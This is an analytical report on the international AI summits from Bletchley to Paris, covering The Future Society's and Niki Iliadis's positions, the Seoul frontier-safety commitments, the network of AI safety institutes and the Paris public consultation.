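# Niki Iliadis and The Future Society on the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris and beyond

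## Niki Iliadis, The Future Society and the Bletchley summit

The AI summits are a series of government-hosted meetings on AI governance. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the meetings usually produce a joint statement and some side agreements. Niki Iliadis has worked on the series from the civil society side. She leads international AI governance at The Future Society (TFS), a think tank that ran an official consultation for the Paris summit and later published its own assessment of the results.

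### Iliadis and her organisation

Iliadis came to this work from the UK Parliament, where she managed the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal cross-party group that gathered evidence on AI's economic and social effects to influence national policy. An early Federation of American Scientists profile, *Niki Iliadis*, lists her as a senior policy researcher at The Future Society (TFS). Her later author page on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Niki Iliadis*, lists her as TFS's Director of AI and the Rule of Law and says she also handled its policy work in the United States. According to her TFS staff page, *Niki Iliadis*, she now manages its relations with the OECD, the UN and UNESCO. She also oversees the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual international meeting that TFS co-founded in 2019 under the auspices of the Greek presidency.

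TFS is a nonprofit based in the United States and Europe that has advised decision-makers since 2014. According to its profile on Idealist, *The Future Society*, it aims to develop, advocate for and help implement AI governance mechanisms, including both laws and voluntary codes. It helped draft the national AI policy that Rwanda's cabinet approved in April 2023, and Rwanda was among the governments at Bletchley seven months later. Its current programme, described in The Future Society's *International AI Governance*, involves building support for red lines (outright prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI whose harm would be unacceptable), setting up cross-border reporting of AI incidents, and helping middle powers write rules for powerful systems. TFS therefore assesses the summits as a participant in the process and an advocate with its own positions.

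This report treats those assessments as Iliadis's views only where she signed or said them, and otherwise as those of The Future Society (TFS). Her TFS staff page lists some two dozen "related resources", but they are not all her writings. The list includes policy reports alongside news of the Rwandan cabinet's decision, an invitation to a conference and an announcement that TFS had joined a US government consortium. She signed two posts about the Athens Roundtable for the OECD's site, one dated 26 October 2023 and the other titled *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance* (2024). The OECD notes that the opinions in such posts belong solely to their authors. Iliadis probably shaped much of TFS's other material, since she runs the portfolio, but that is a guess about how an office works and not evidence of who held which opinion.

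### How a summit produces a text

A summit of this kind has no charter or fixed membership, and the host picks the subject and the guests. The UK published five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, about eight weeks before the summit. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations to take, joint research on evaluating models, and a showcase of beneficial uses.

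The UK government then held 24 consultation events with partners such as the Royal Society and the trade body techUK, according to its summary of this phase, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Participants raised deepfakes, bias, job losses and the danger that heavy compliance costs would favour the largest firms. But the government had set the summit's objectives before inviting these views, and it said openly that the summit would deal predominantly with frontier risk and that few people could attend. The consultation therefore had little chance of changing the questions on the agenda, though it could enrich the discussion of them.

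Governments then negotiate the text in private. At Bletchley, they agreed on their declaration on 1 November, the first day of a two-day meeting, which makes sense only if officials had already settled the wording for leaders and ministers to endorse. This process favours wording that every government can accept, including those of the United States and China.

At Bletchley, issues that could not pass this filter went to two other places, one of which was a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on 2 November ten countries and the European Union met ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and agreed a plan for testing frontier models. China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, was not part of this agreement, nor were India, Brazil or any African state. Participating governments undertook, "depending on their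 circumstances", to develop state-led evaluation, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

The UK government published the rest on its own authority in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which contains the boldest ideas of the two days. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One suggestion was that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone proved it safe, and make it pass through "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its operators. No government committed to any of this, but the participants agreed to return to the ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

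The next hosts, South Korea and France, would decide whether to follow up on Bletchley. The series has no secretariat, a standing office that would run it between meetings and track what its members promised. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called the arrangement an "improvised sequence of summits". They thought that meeting regularly without a formal framework had kept governments and companies responsive to a fast-moving technology, but they worried that the series depended on its hosts. The first hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, and later ones might not. They proposed a small semi-permanent team that would work across summits, and a "troika" in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together. Bletchley had neither, and by early 2025 France had widened the agenda and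 replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, saw the list of countries as the achievement. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) credits the UK with insisting that China be invited, despite reported resistance from other governments and disquiet among parliamentarians, and so with getting the United States and China to agree on one set of principles. It concedes that the principles are not legally binding.

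The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models, and certain narrow systems capable of harm, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores. It therefore does not go out of date as quickly as a number would, but regulators have no measurable standard to apply to a particular model, and companies can argue that their products fall outside the definition.

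The signatories saw danger both from people who deliberately misuse models and from models that escape their developers' control because their behaviour does not match human intentions. They said both risks are hard to manage, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. In the declaration's strongest sentence, they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It was new in 2023 for China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya to all sign such a statement, and this is the main reason to take the declaration seriously.

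The Bletchley Declaration states that developers of the most powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The next sentence is weaker and only encourages "all relevant actors" to be transparent, in a "context-appropriate" way, about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The companies did not sign the declaration. They made their own promises in the testing plan of the following day and, more fully, at Seoul six months later.

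The governments promised each other little, and nothing that required them to pass a law or stop a model. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop risk-based policies at home, accepting that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They would also support an international network of research on frontier safety, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, including once in the resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

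The declaration lacks several things that a binding agreement would need. It sets no risk threshold, meaning a level of danger fixed in advance at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It gives no dates except for the next meeting, creates no body to check progress, and sets no consequence for a signatory that does nothing. It also does not address military AI or whether developers should release the most capable models openly. Open release did come up at the summit, where the UK government noted a debate between those who saw open models as a particular safety risk and those who valued them for innovation and transparency.

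The Bletchley summit also led to more concrete steps than its declaration. All the countries present backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, which later became part of an international network. Neither step depended on the declaration's wording, though the report was one way to act on its promise of shared science.

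### What Iliadis and TFS said at the time

Iliadis appears to have published no direct comment on the declaration. Her signed article of 26 October 2023 came out six days before governments agreed the text and discussed the meeting she was about to hold in Washington. Her *Niki Iliadis* page lists the article as "Bridging the gap in AI governance and the rule of law".

TFS said almost as little about the summit. In a press release of 13 November, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington*, The Future Society (2023) mentioned it in half a sentence, in a survey of the year that also covered the Biden administration's executive order on AI, Chinese rules on generative AI and the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act. TFS called all of these "policy windows" and urged governments to act on them with effective mechanisms, but offered no judgement on Bletchley. The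 international publications that TFS lists include a contribution to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, but nothing devoted to the first summit.

The roundtable, held on 30 November and 1 December 2023, better shows where TFS put its effort that autumn. It took place at George Washington University, and its co-hosts included the OECD, UNESCO and the World Bank. While Bletchley had started from what models might become able to do, the roundtable's agenda, in George Washington University's *Athens Roundtable* (2023), started from the growing power of large technology companies, regulatory capture (when an industry comes to steer its own regulators) and threats to democracy. The guests also differed. Five members of the US Congress spoke, mostly about legislation, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023). Senator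 Brian Schatz wanted labels on AI-generated content and a federal commission to design a regulatory structure. Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that Congress had once had a chance to restrain social media companies and "failed to act".

TFS afterwards published eight recommendations from these two days and presented them as the outcome of the discussions, so they are not a statement of Iliadis's own position or a response to Bletchley. TFS's 2023 submissions to the US government show more clearly what it wanted. By its own summary, it asked for third-party audits of general-purpose AI, tools for affected people to contest decisions, and regulation that applies across sectors. The Bletchley signatories shared TFS's interest in evaluating models, but they required no audits and created no right to contest decisions. One could reasonably infer that TFS found the declaration thin, but it did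 not say so on record in 2023.

### A first consensus, or the wrong priorities

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, welcomed the declaration on the day it appeared. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) was impressed by the range of governments prepared to agree that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, which he took as a sign of "far more room for agreement than is often perceived". But he had substantial reservations. He wrote that the safety policies leading companies had released the week before lacked key detail, and that the science of evaluation, on which the declaration relies heavily, was immature. He considered it exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of systems that can act freely in open-ended settings. He also warned that attention to frontier AI must not draw effort away from harms that AI was already doing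 to vulnerable people.

A group of civil society participants made that last point their main one in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), signed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and nine other organisations and individuals. They pointed to management software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions on social benefits and biometric systems at borders, and argued that a decade of evidence on such harms already justified mandatory testing and transparency. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones, with legal liability and sanctions. They wrote that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". They also objected that the organisers had invited only a small part of civil society and had treated a narrow section of the industry as the chief experts on risk.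 TFS did not sign, but only summit participants could, so we cannot infer its opinion from this.

In the Bletchley declaration, governments listed fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among the issues that need attention, and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. But both items on the agenda at the end of the text concern frontier risk, as does the commitment to further summits. For everything else, the governments simply welcomed efforts under way in other forums. The communique's signatories were therefore right that the programme of work neglected present harms, although a defender of the summit could fairly reply that those other forums existed and that none of them specialised in frontier models.

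Their case against voluntary measures is harder to answer. Even participants in the summit had told the UK government that such commitments would eventually need the force of law, and the declaration does nothing to make them binding. Ó hÉigeartaigh was less insistent on legislation, but he too wanted external oversight of the companies, and he judged the declaration by the concrete cooperation that followed it. The Royal Society (2023) likewise expected much of the hard work to fall to the summits in South Korea and France. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted governments at the Seoul summit to agree on international standards and monitoring, and to decide which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself, but the declaration did not oblige the Korean hosts to take up his request.

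## The Seoul company commitments and the network of safety institutes

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two agreements that Bletchley had not. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks, and a group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. Under the commitments, each company judges the danger of its own models. The network of institutes, which was TFS's main focus, might have given governments a shared way to check those judgements.

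### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the first signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu's signature is notable because China had stayed outside the testing plan agreed at Bletchley.

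Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it will find and manage severe risks from its frontier models. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company also sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and monitors how close the model is to them. It then explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds, and what it will do if the model reaches one.

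Companies could choose what kind of threshold to use. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers can test for this, but these tests don't measure how likely an attack is. A risk threshold limits the danger itself, for example by requiring that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a set number of percentage points. That is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably. Either way, the companies promised to explain how they had arrived at their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

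In their strongest promise, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough. But each company sets its own risk threshold, tests its own model and estimates the risk that remains. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, so a company that wanted to release a model could move the threshold without breaking the commitment.

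The commitments are voluntary, with no inspector and no penalty for breaking them. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, though they should still share more with trusted actors. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could say so and still comply. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report begun at Bletchley, welcomed the commitments but thought that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

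### Which companies published

Three months before the deadline, Adan, Guest and Araujo knew of only three published frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Others followed. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows additions as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

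In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, including ten of the original sixteen. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The twelve include the leading American developers, so the commitments reached most of the companies that mattered most. Still, the promise required only a document, and ten months after the deadline neither the three Chinese signatories nor Mistral, whose home government hosted the Paris summit, had produced one.

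A company can publish a framework without keeping its Seoul commitments. In a review of company practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds and that Google DeepMind attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Both companies had promised that explanation at Seoul. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions another outside check, a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" that civil society released after the deadline.

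California has since turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The law may do little about the smaller companies missing from METR's list.

### What TFS expected of the network

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, saw how the two Seoul agreements could support each other. The institutes had the technical staff to work out what a good framework contains and how to verify that a company follows it, which would make it easier to tell serious frameworks from superficial ones. Adan and colleagues wanted the institutes to let others decide what level of risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence.

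The institutes were new, and their funding varied widely. The first ten members of the international network of institutes, known as the AISI Network, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a Microsoft-funded paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The UK institute had about £50 million. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute.

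TFS published a report on the network, *Weaving a Safety Net*, shortly before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. TFS presented the report's main points in *Safer together* (2024), an article for the OECD's AI policy site. Neither can be taken as Iliadis's own opinion. The OECD's author page *Frank Ryan* lists the article under Ryan, a TFS associate, but Iliadis's page there does not list it. TFS lists the report on her staff page, but not all the resources there are her own work.

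TFS expected four gains from closer cooperation. The easiest to achieve was shared knowledge, through joint tests, staff exchanges and workshops. But Adan and colleagues thought that while institutes could safely share testing software or definitions of an incident, they might withhold techniques for drawing out a model's hidden capabilities, since rivals could use these techniques to build stronger systems.

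The second gain was a faster response to incidents. If a breach in a widely used AI system spreads across borders, institutes that have already agreed how to share data and reach each other in an emergency will lose less time. TFS also hoped the institutes would specialise, with one concentrating on incidents, say, and another on technical evaluations, so that they would compete less for scarce experts. It warned, though, that an institute relying on a partner for critical work could lose that partner after an election or a diplomatic quarrel. CSIS thought it was too early to assign roles because most of the institutes were only months old, but it wanted the more mature ones to take on more.

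Mutual recognition, the last of the four, is the most ambitious. One institute's test results would be credible to all the others, so developers wouldn't have to repeat tests in ten places. For this to work, the institutes would have to use comparable methods and see each other's results. CSIS thought that they first needed a common understanding of basic terms such as "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might refuse voluntary tests if the findings were shared too widely, and that governments would guard anything relevant to national security. Only the EU's member body had regulatory powers, according to CSIS, so for most of the others a recognised test would have had no legal effect.

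TFS acknowledged that national priorities, differing regulations, uneven resources and sensitive data would be obstacles. But it treated these mostly as coordination problems, and its main remedy was a secretariat.

### Three ways to run a secretariat

The secretariat would align research, standardise evaluations, manage the admission of members and raise money. TFS described three models without choosing one. The table shows its comparison from *Safer together*, with some inferences where TFS gave no information.

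| Model | Continuity | Bias | Speed | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating between members, like the G7 presidency | Weak, since knowledge can disappear at each handover | Low, since every member has a turn at setting the agenda | Frequent transitions slow long-term work | New hosts bring new strengths but may change the priorities |
| Fixed in one country | Strong, with stable staff and long-term plans | The host may dominate and put other members off | Existing offices and contacts help | Steady, but may follow the host's interests |
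| Hosted by the UN or OECD | Strong, with a permanent home and shared funding | Low, with a place for countries that have no institute | Procedures may delay responses and dealings with companies | Frontier risks may lose out to broader concerns |

TFS gave the World Bank as its example of a secretariat in one country. The Bank is an intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Washington, so the second and third models are less distinct than they look.

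Suppose a rotating secretariat is due to pass from Canada to Japan on 1 July. On 29 June, Singapore's institute reports that criminals are using a popular American model to break into hospital computers in several countries. The Canadian team has the report and knows whom to call at the developer. Two days later the Japanese team takes over, and unless the Canadians stay on, it has to find out again which hospitals are affected and what the company has already disclosed. A secretariat fixed in Washington would keep the same staff and could probably reach the developer within hours, but other members might suspect it of protecting an American company. An OECD secretariat would also keep its staff and would have less reason to protect anyone, but it might need clearance before circulating a warning, and the developer might hesitate to give it the data.

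A rotating system can reduce this problem by making hosts overlap, as Velasco and colleagues proposed for the summits with their "troika". Adan and colleagues preferred to combine a few permanent staff from the most developed institutes, at that time those of the UK and the United States, with one to three rotating members. In the hospital case, the permanent staff would carry on. CSIS was more critical of rotation, which it thought could be ineffectual and could favour whichever country held the post. It wanted members to have influence in proportion to their contributions, and expected this to put the Americans and the British in charge. That would probably be efficient, but it would also worsen the bias that worried TFS, because most of the companies whose models the institutes test are American, and CSIS openly wanted the network to extend American leadership.

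TFS counted faster incident response among the network's four main benefits, but its long list of possible tasks for the secretariat does not include handling incidents. In the hospital case, whether anyone is responsible for handling the incident matters more than the type of secretariat.

TFS's advice on the United Nations follows from the same trade-off between reach and focus. It called the UN an indispensable partner because of its credibility and near-universal membership. It suggested that the institutes contribute technical advice to the UN's planned scientific panel and policy dialogue on AI, but recommended that the network engage selectively, choosing work that preserved its independence and specialised expertise. A body of ten members with a few dozen staff each could easily spend its time servicing UN meetings. TFS also asked the UN to balance the network's advice with that of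 other states, so that countries without institutes would still have a say. This advice is reasonable, but it is in some tension with the option of a UN-hosted secretariat. The OECD seems a better host on TFS's own account, since it already monitors AI incidents and the G7's code of conduct for developers.

### What the network became

The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the member bodies as technical organisations in its mission statement. The United States, South Korea, Australia and philanthropic organisations together committed more than $11 million to safety research, including work on detecting synthetic content, according to SIIA, a software industry association.

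Joint testing became the network's most practical activity. By July 2025, when its directors met in Vancouver, the network had completed a third exercise, this one on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. Australian organisations contributed to both. The exercise is good evidence for the first and third gains TFS expected, shared knowledge and specialisation, and the members ran it without a secretariat.

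In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits the word "safety", as the trade publication MLex noted in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK institute had dropped the word ten months earlier, when it became the AI Security Institute, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

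The British government presented the new name as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. The new name describes a method without the purpose that the old one included, and the network's work shows some sign of this change, though it had arguably been doing measurement all along. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what members agreed on, and nearly all of it concerned how to design, run and report a test properly. Whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a model could cause real harm was still an open question.

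The members completed their first guidance document in July 2026, when they met again in Seoul. It advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's capabilities and making results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Mutual recognition requires comparable results, so the guidance is progress towards TFS's fourth gain, but the members have announced neither an agreement to accept each other's tests nor a joint emergency procedure. TFS has since made incident preparedness a campaign of its own. The network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its launch, although TFS, CSIS and IAPS had all favoured some way of bringing in more countries.

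As far as the public announcements show, the members did not create a secretariat either. The UK took the title of Network Coordinator in December 2025. This arrangement comes closest to TFS's model of a fixed host and partly supports CSIS's view that the best-resourced institutes should lead. The UK is a plausible choice because its institute was already doing much of the organising in 2024. However, the AI Security Institute says the UK holds the role "in 2026". If another country takes over, the network will face the handover problem that TFS warned about, with no permanent staff to provide continuity.

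## The Paris summit's turn from safety to action and the test against its consultation

France held the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chairs. Participants came from more than 100 countries and discussed far more subjects than the guests at Bletchley had. The organisers had asked the public what the summit should do, through a consultation that TFS helped to run. On 28 February, TFS compared the summit's results with the consultation's recommendations and concluded that the summit had implemented 55% of them.

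### A wider programme

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, South Korea named its own only after Seoul, and France chose "AI Action Summit". In *AI Action Summit* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry gave the summit three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. The programme had five work streams, on AI in public services, the future of work, culture and innovation, trust, and global AI governance. More than 800 people had been meeting in contact groups since summer 2024 to prepare the work streams.

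The summit placed safety under "trust" and reduced its role even there. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and moved a discussion of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report to a side event. Governments had backed this report at Bletchley. About 100 experts wrote its 298 pages with the support of over 30 countries, including France, as Wildeford points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. Bengio presented it on the evening of 11 February at an event that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) had co-organised.

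The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, saw this as a deliberate change of course. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and a programme with no follow-up on the commitments companies had made in Seoul. The lack of follow-up is more serious, because the companies' safety frameworks were due by the summit.

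### What governments signed

The summit's joint text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in English. The signatories affirmed six priorities: making AI accessible to narrow digital divides; ensuring that it is open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation without market concentration; achieving good effects on jobs; making AI sustainable for people and the planet; and improving the coordination of international governance.

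Nine founding countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, which became the Current AI foundation. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. Fifteen months earlier, many of the same governments had acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm. The Paris statement includes no such acknowledgment, and it mentions neither the safety institutes nor Bengio's report. Its closing list of upcoming meetings omits the next summit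 in the series.

Like the Bletchley Declaration, this text was ready before its summit began. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member states had voted to endorse it by 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the opening, so campaigners in Paris were too late to change it.

The best count of signatories is 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. It comes from the list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which the French president's office issued on the summit's last day, and the Canadian list matches it name for name. Press accounts disagree about the number. Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* gives 61 countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 63 signatories, counting 61 countries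 and the same two bodies, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 73 by adding international organisations, research institutes and the company Hugging Face, but it also counts Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

### The American and British refusals

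The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement. The British government said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. HRD reported that a spokesperson told the Guardian that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. A minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was siding with Washington, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether the government objected to any particular passage or just wanted to stay on good terms with President Trump and American investors.

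The American government gave no reason at the time for not signing. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and criticised cooperation with China, which did sign. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason. That is plausible, but nobody in the administration confirmed it.

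Britain and the United States seem to have refused to sign for opposite reasons. Britain complained that the statement contained too little on security and governance, while Vance's speech suggests that Washington opposed any governance at all. A stronger text on safety might have persuaded Britain, but it would hardly have persuaded the United States. Wildeford adds Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines to the Bletchley signatories missing from the Paris list. The American refusal meant that Paris lost the joint American and Chinese endorsement that Britain had won at Bletchley.

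### Who answered the consultation

Five organisations ran the consultation in partnership with the French presidency: TFS, Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the French National Digital Council and Make.org, a company that runs online debates. *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024) describes the method. Anyone could use Make.org's site, in English or French, to submit ideas and vote on other people's. Academics, research institutes and civil society organisations could also send written contributions on the summit's themes through a separate platform. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the exercise.

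The citizens' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), records 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes (about ten per participant) and 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502. Make.org's results page lists 649 proposals and does not explain the difference. The Future Society led the expert side, which drew on more than 200 experts and organisations from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific bodies on five continents. It did not invite AI companies, so the people who asked for checks on those companies would not be subject to them.

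Because participants chose themselves, the large numbers are less informative than they look. A random sample of 11,661 people would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but that calculation does not apply to people who saw a link and cared enough to click it. The results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, shows some of the skew. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 35 to 44 cast 8% and make up 15%. Men and women were fairly balanced. The population figures come from France's statistical office, so the comparison shows only how closely voters resembled the French population, although the consultation was addressed to the whole world.

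France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, acknowledged a degree of "community bias" in a later online consultation of its own in *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026). Citizen panels are a better way to measure public opinion than an open call. Democracy Without Borders describes a coalition that plans panels matched to each country's population by age, gender and education, whose members learn about the subject and discuss it before reaching a view. An open call is more useful for collecting arguments and showing which ideas divide even the people who choose to take part.

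### Constructive vigilance

Make.org put a proposal in the "consensus zone" if more than 60% of votes were in favour, then raised the threshold to 63% to pick out the clearest cases. It classed proposals with less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against as controversial. Grouping similar proposals gave fifteen popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

The most popular idea, with 86% agreement, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society. Harmonised ethics and global governance had 85%, using AI to protect democracies 84%, and stronger legal frameworks 81%. Participants also liked AI for medical diagnosis and for predicting natural disasters. They were divided about its place in schools and courts, and about using it to simplify administrative procedures, which was the idea that attracted the most proposals (56).

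Caroline Jeanmaire of TFS presented these results and those of the experts at a side event on 11 February. Renaissance Numérique, a co-organiser, summarised the message as "constructive vigilance", the phrase TFS uses for pursuing AI's potential with strong safeguards. The phrase fits the pattern of the votes, in which people wanted AI for particular purposes and under supervision, but it may be a little too optimistic. More voters supported than opposed two proposals that went further: one to stop using AI altogether (49% to 39%) and one to ban it outright (44% to 38%). Make.org classed both as controversial, which was correct under its own rules. These votes show that some participants rejected AI even with safeguards, but because the group was self-selected, they do not show that the public wants a ban.

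TFS and its partners then drew up fifteen proposed deliverables across five priority areas: global governance, shared safety standards, education, environmental sustainability and public interest uses. The proposals included scientific cooperation on AI risks, a task force on labour market disruption, a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and clear thresholds for oversight. The most pointed was an "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card", which would presumably have compared each company's promises with its record, something the Seoul commitments had no instrument to do.

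These fifteen deliverables differ from the fifteen popular ideas, so support for one list does not carry over to the other. No popular idea mentions a report card or a risk threshold. The 81% who favoured stronger legal frameworks would probably like both, but they voted on broad proposals about regulation, and the specific measures came from the experts and the organisers. TFS can fairly argue that its deliverables answer public concerns, but not that the 81% endorsed them.

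### What 55% could mean

The Future Society counted four main successes: Current AI, the observatories on work, Bengio's International AI Safety Report and a leaderboard of AI models' energy use. It found gaps on risk thresholds, holding companies to their commitments and a formal role for civil society.

A simple tally of the fifteen deliverables could not have produced 55%, since eight would be 53% and nine would be 60%. Half marks would not produce it either, because eight and a half gives 57%, but quarter marks could, because 8.25 out of 15 is exactly 55%. TFS may instead have given each deliverable a percentage and averaged them, weighted the five areas, or scored a different number of items, since six out of eleven also rounds to 55%. Unless it counted something other than the fifteen deliverables, TFS must have made judgements about partial success or relative importance.

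Such judgements are hard to avoid because few of the outcomes match the requests made in the consultation. The table compares some of those requests with what happened. The pairings are interpretations, not TFS's own assessments.

| Request | Outcome in Paris | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy leaderboard and mandatory efficiency standards | A leaderboard | The mandatory standards |
| International task force on labour market disruption | A planned network of observatories on work | A body with the job of responding |
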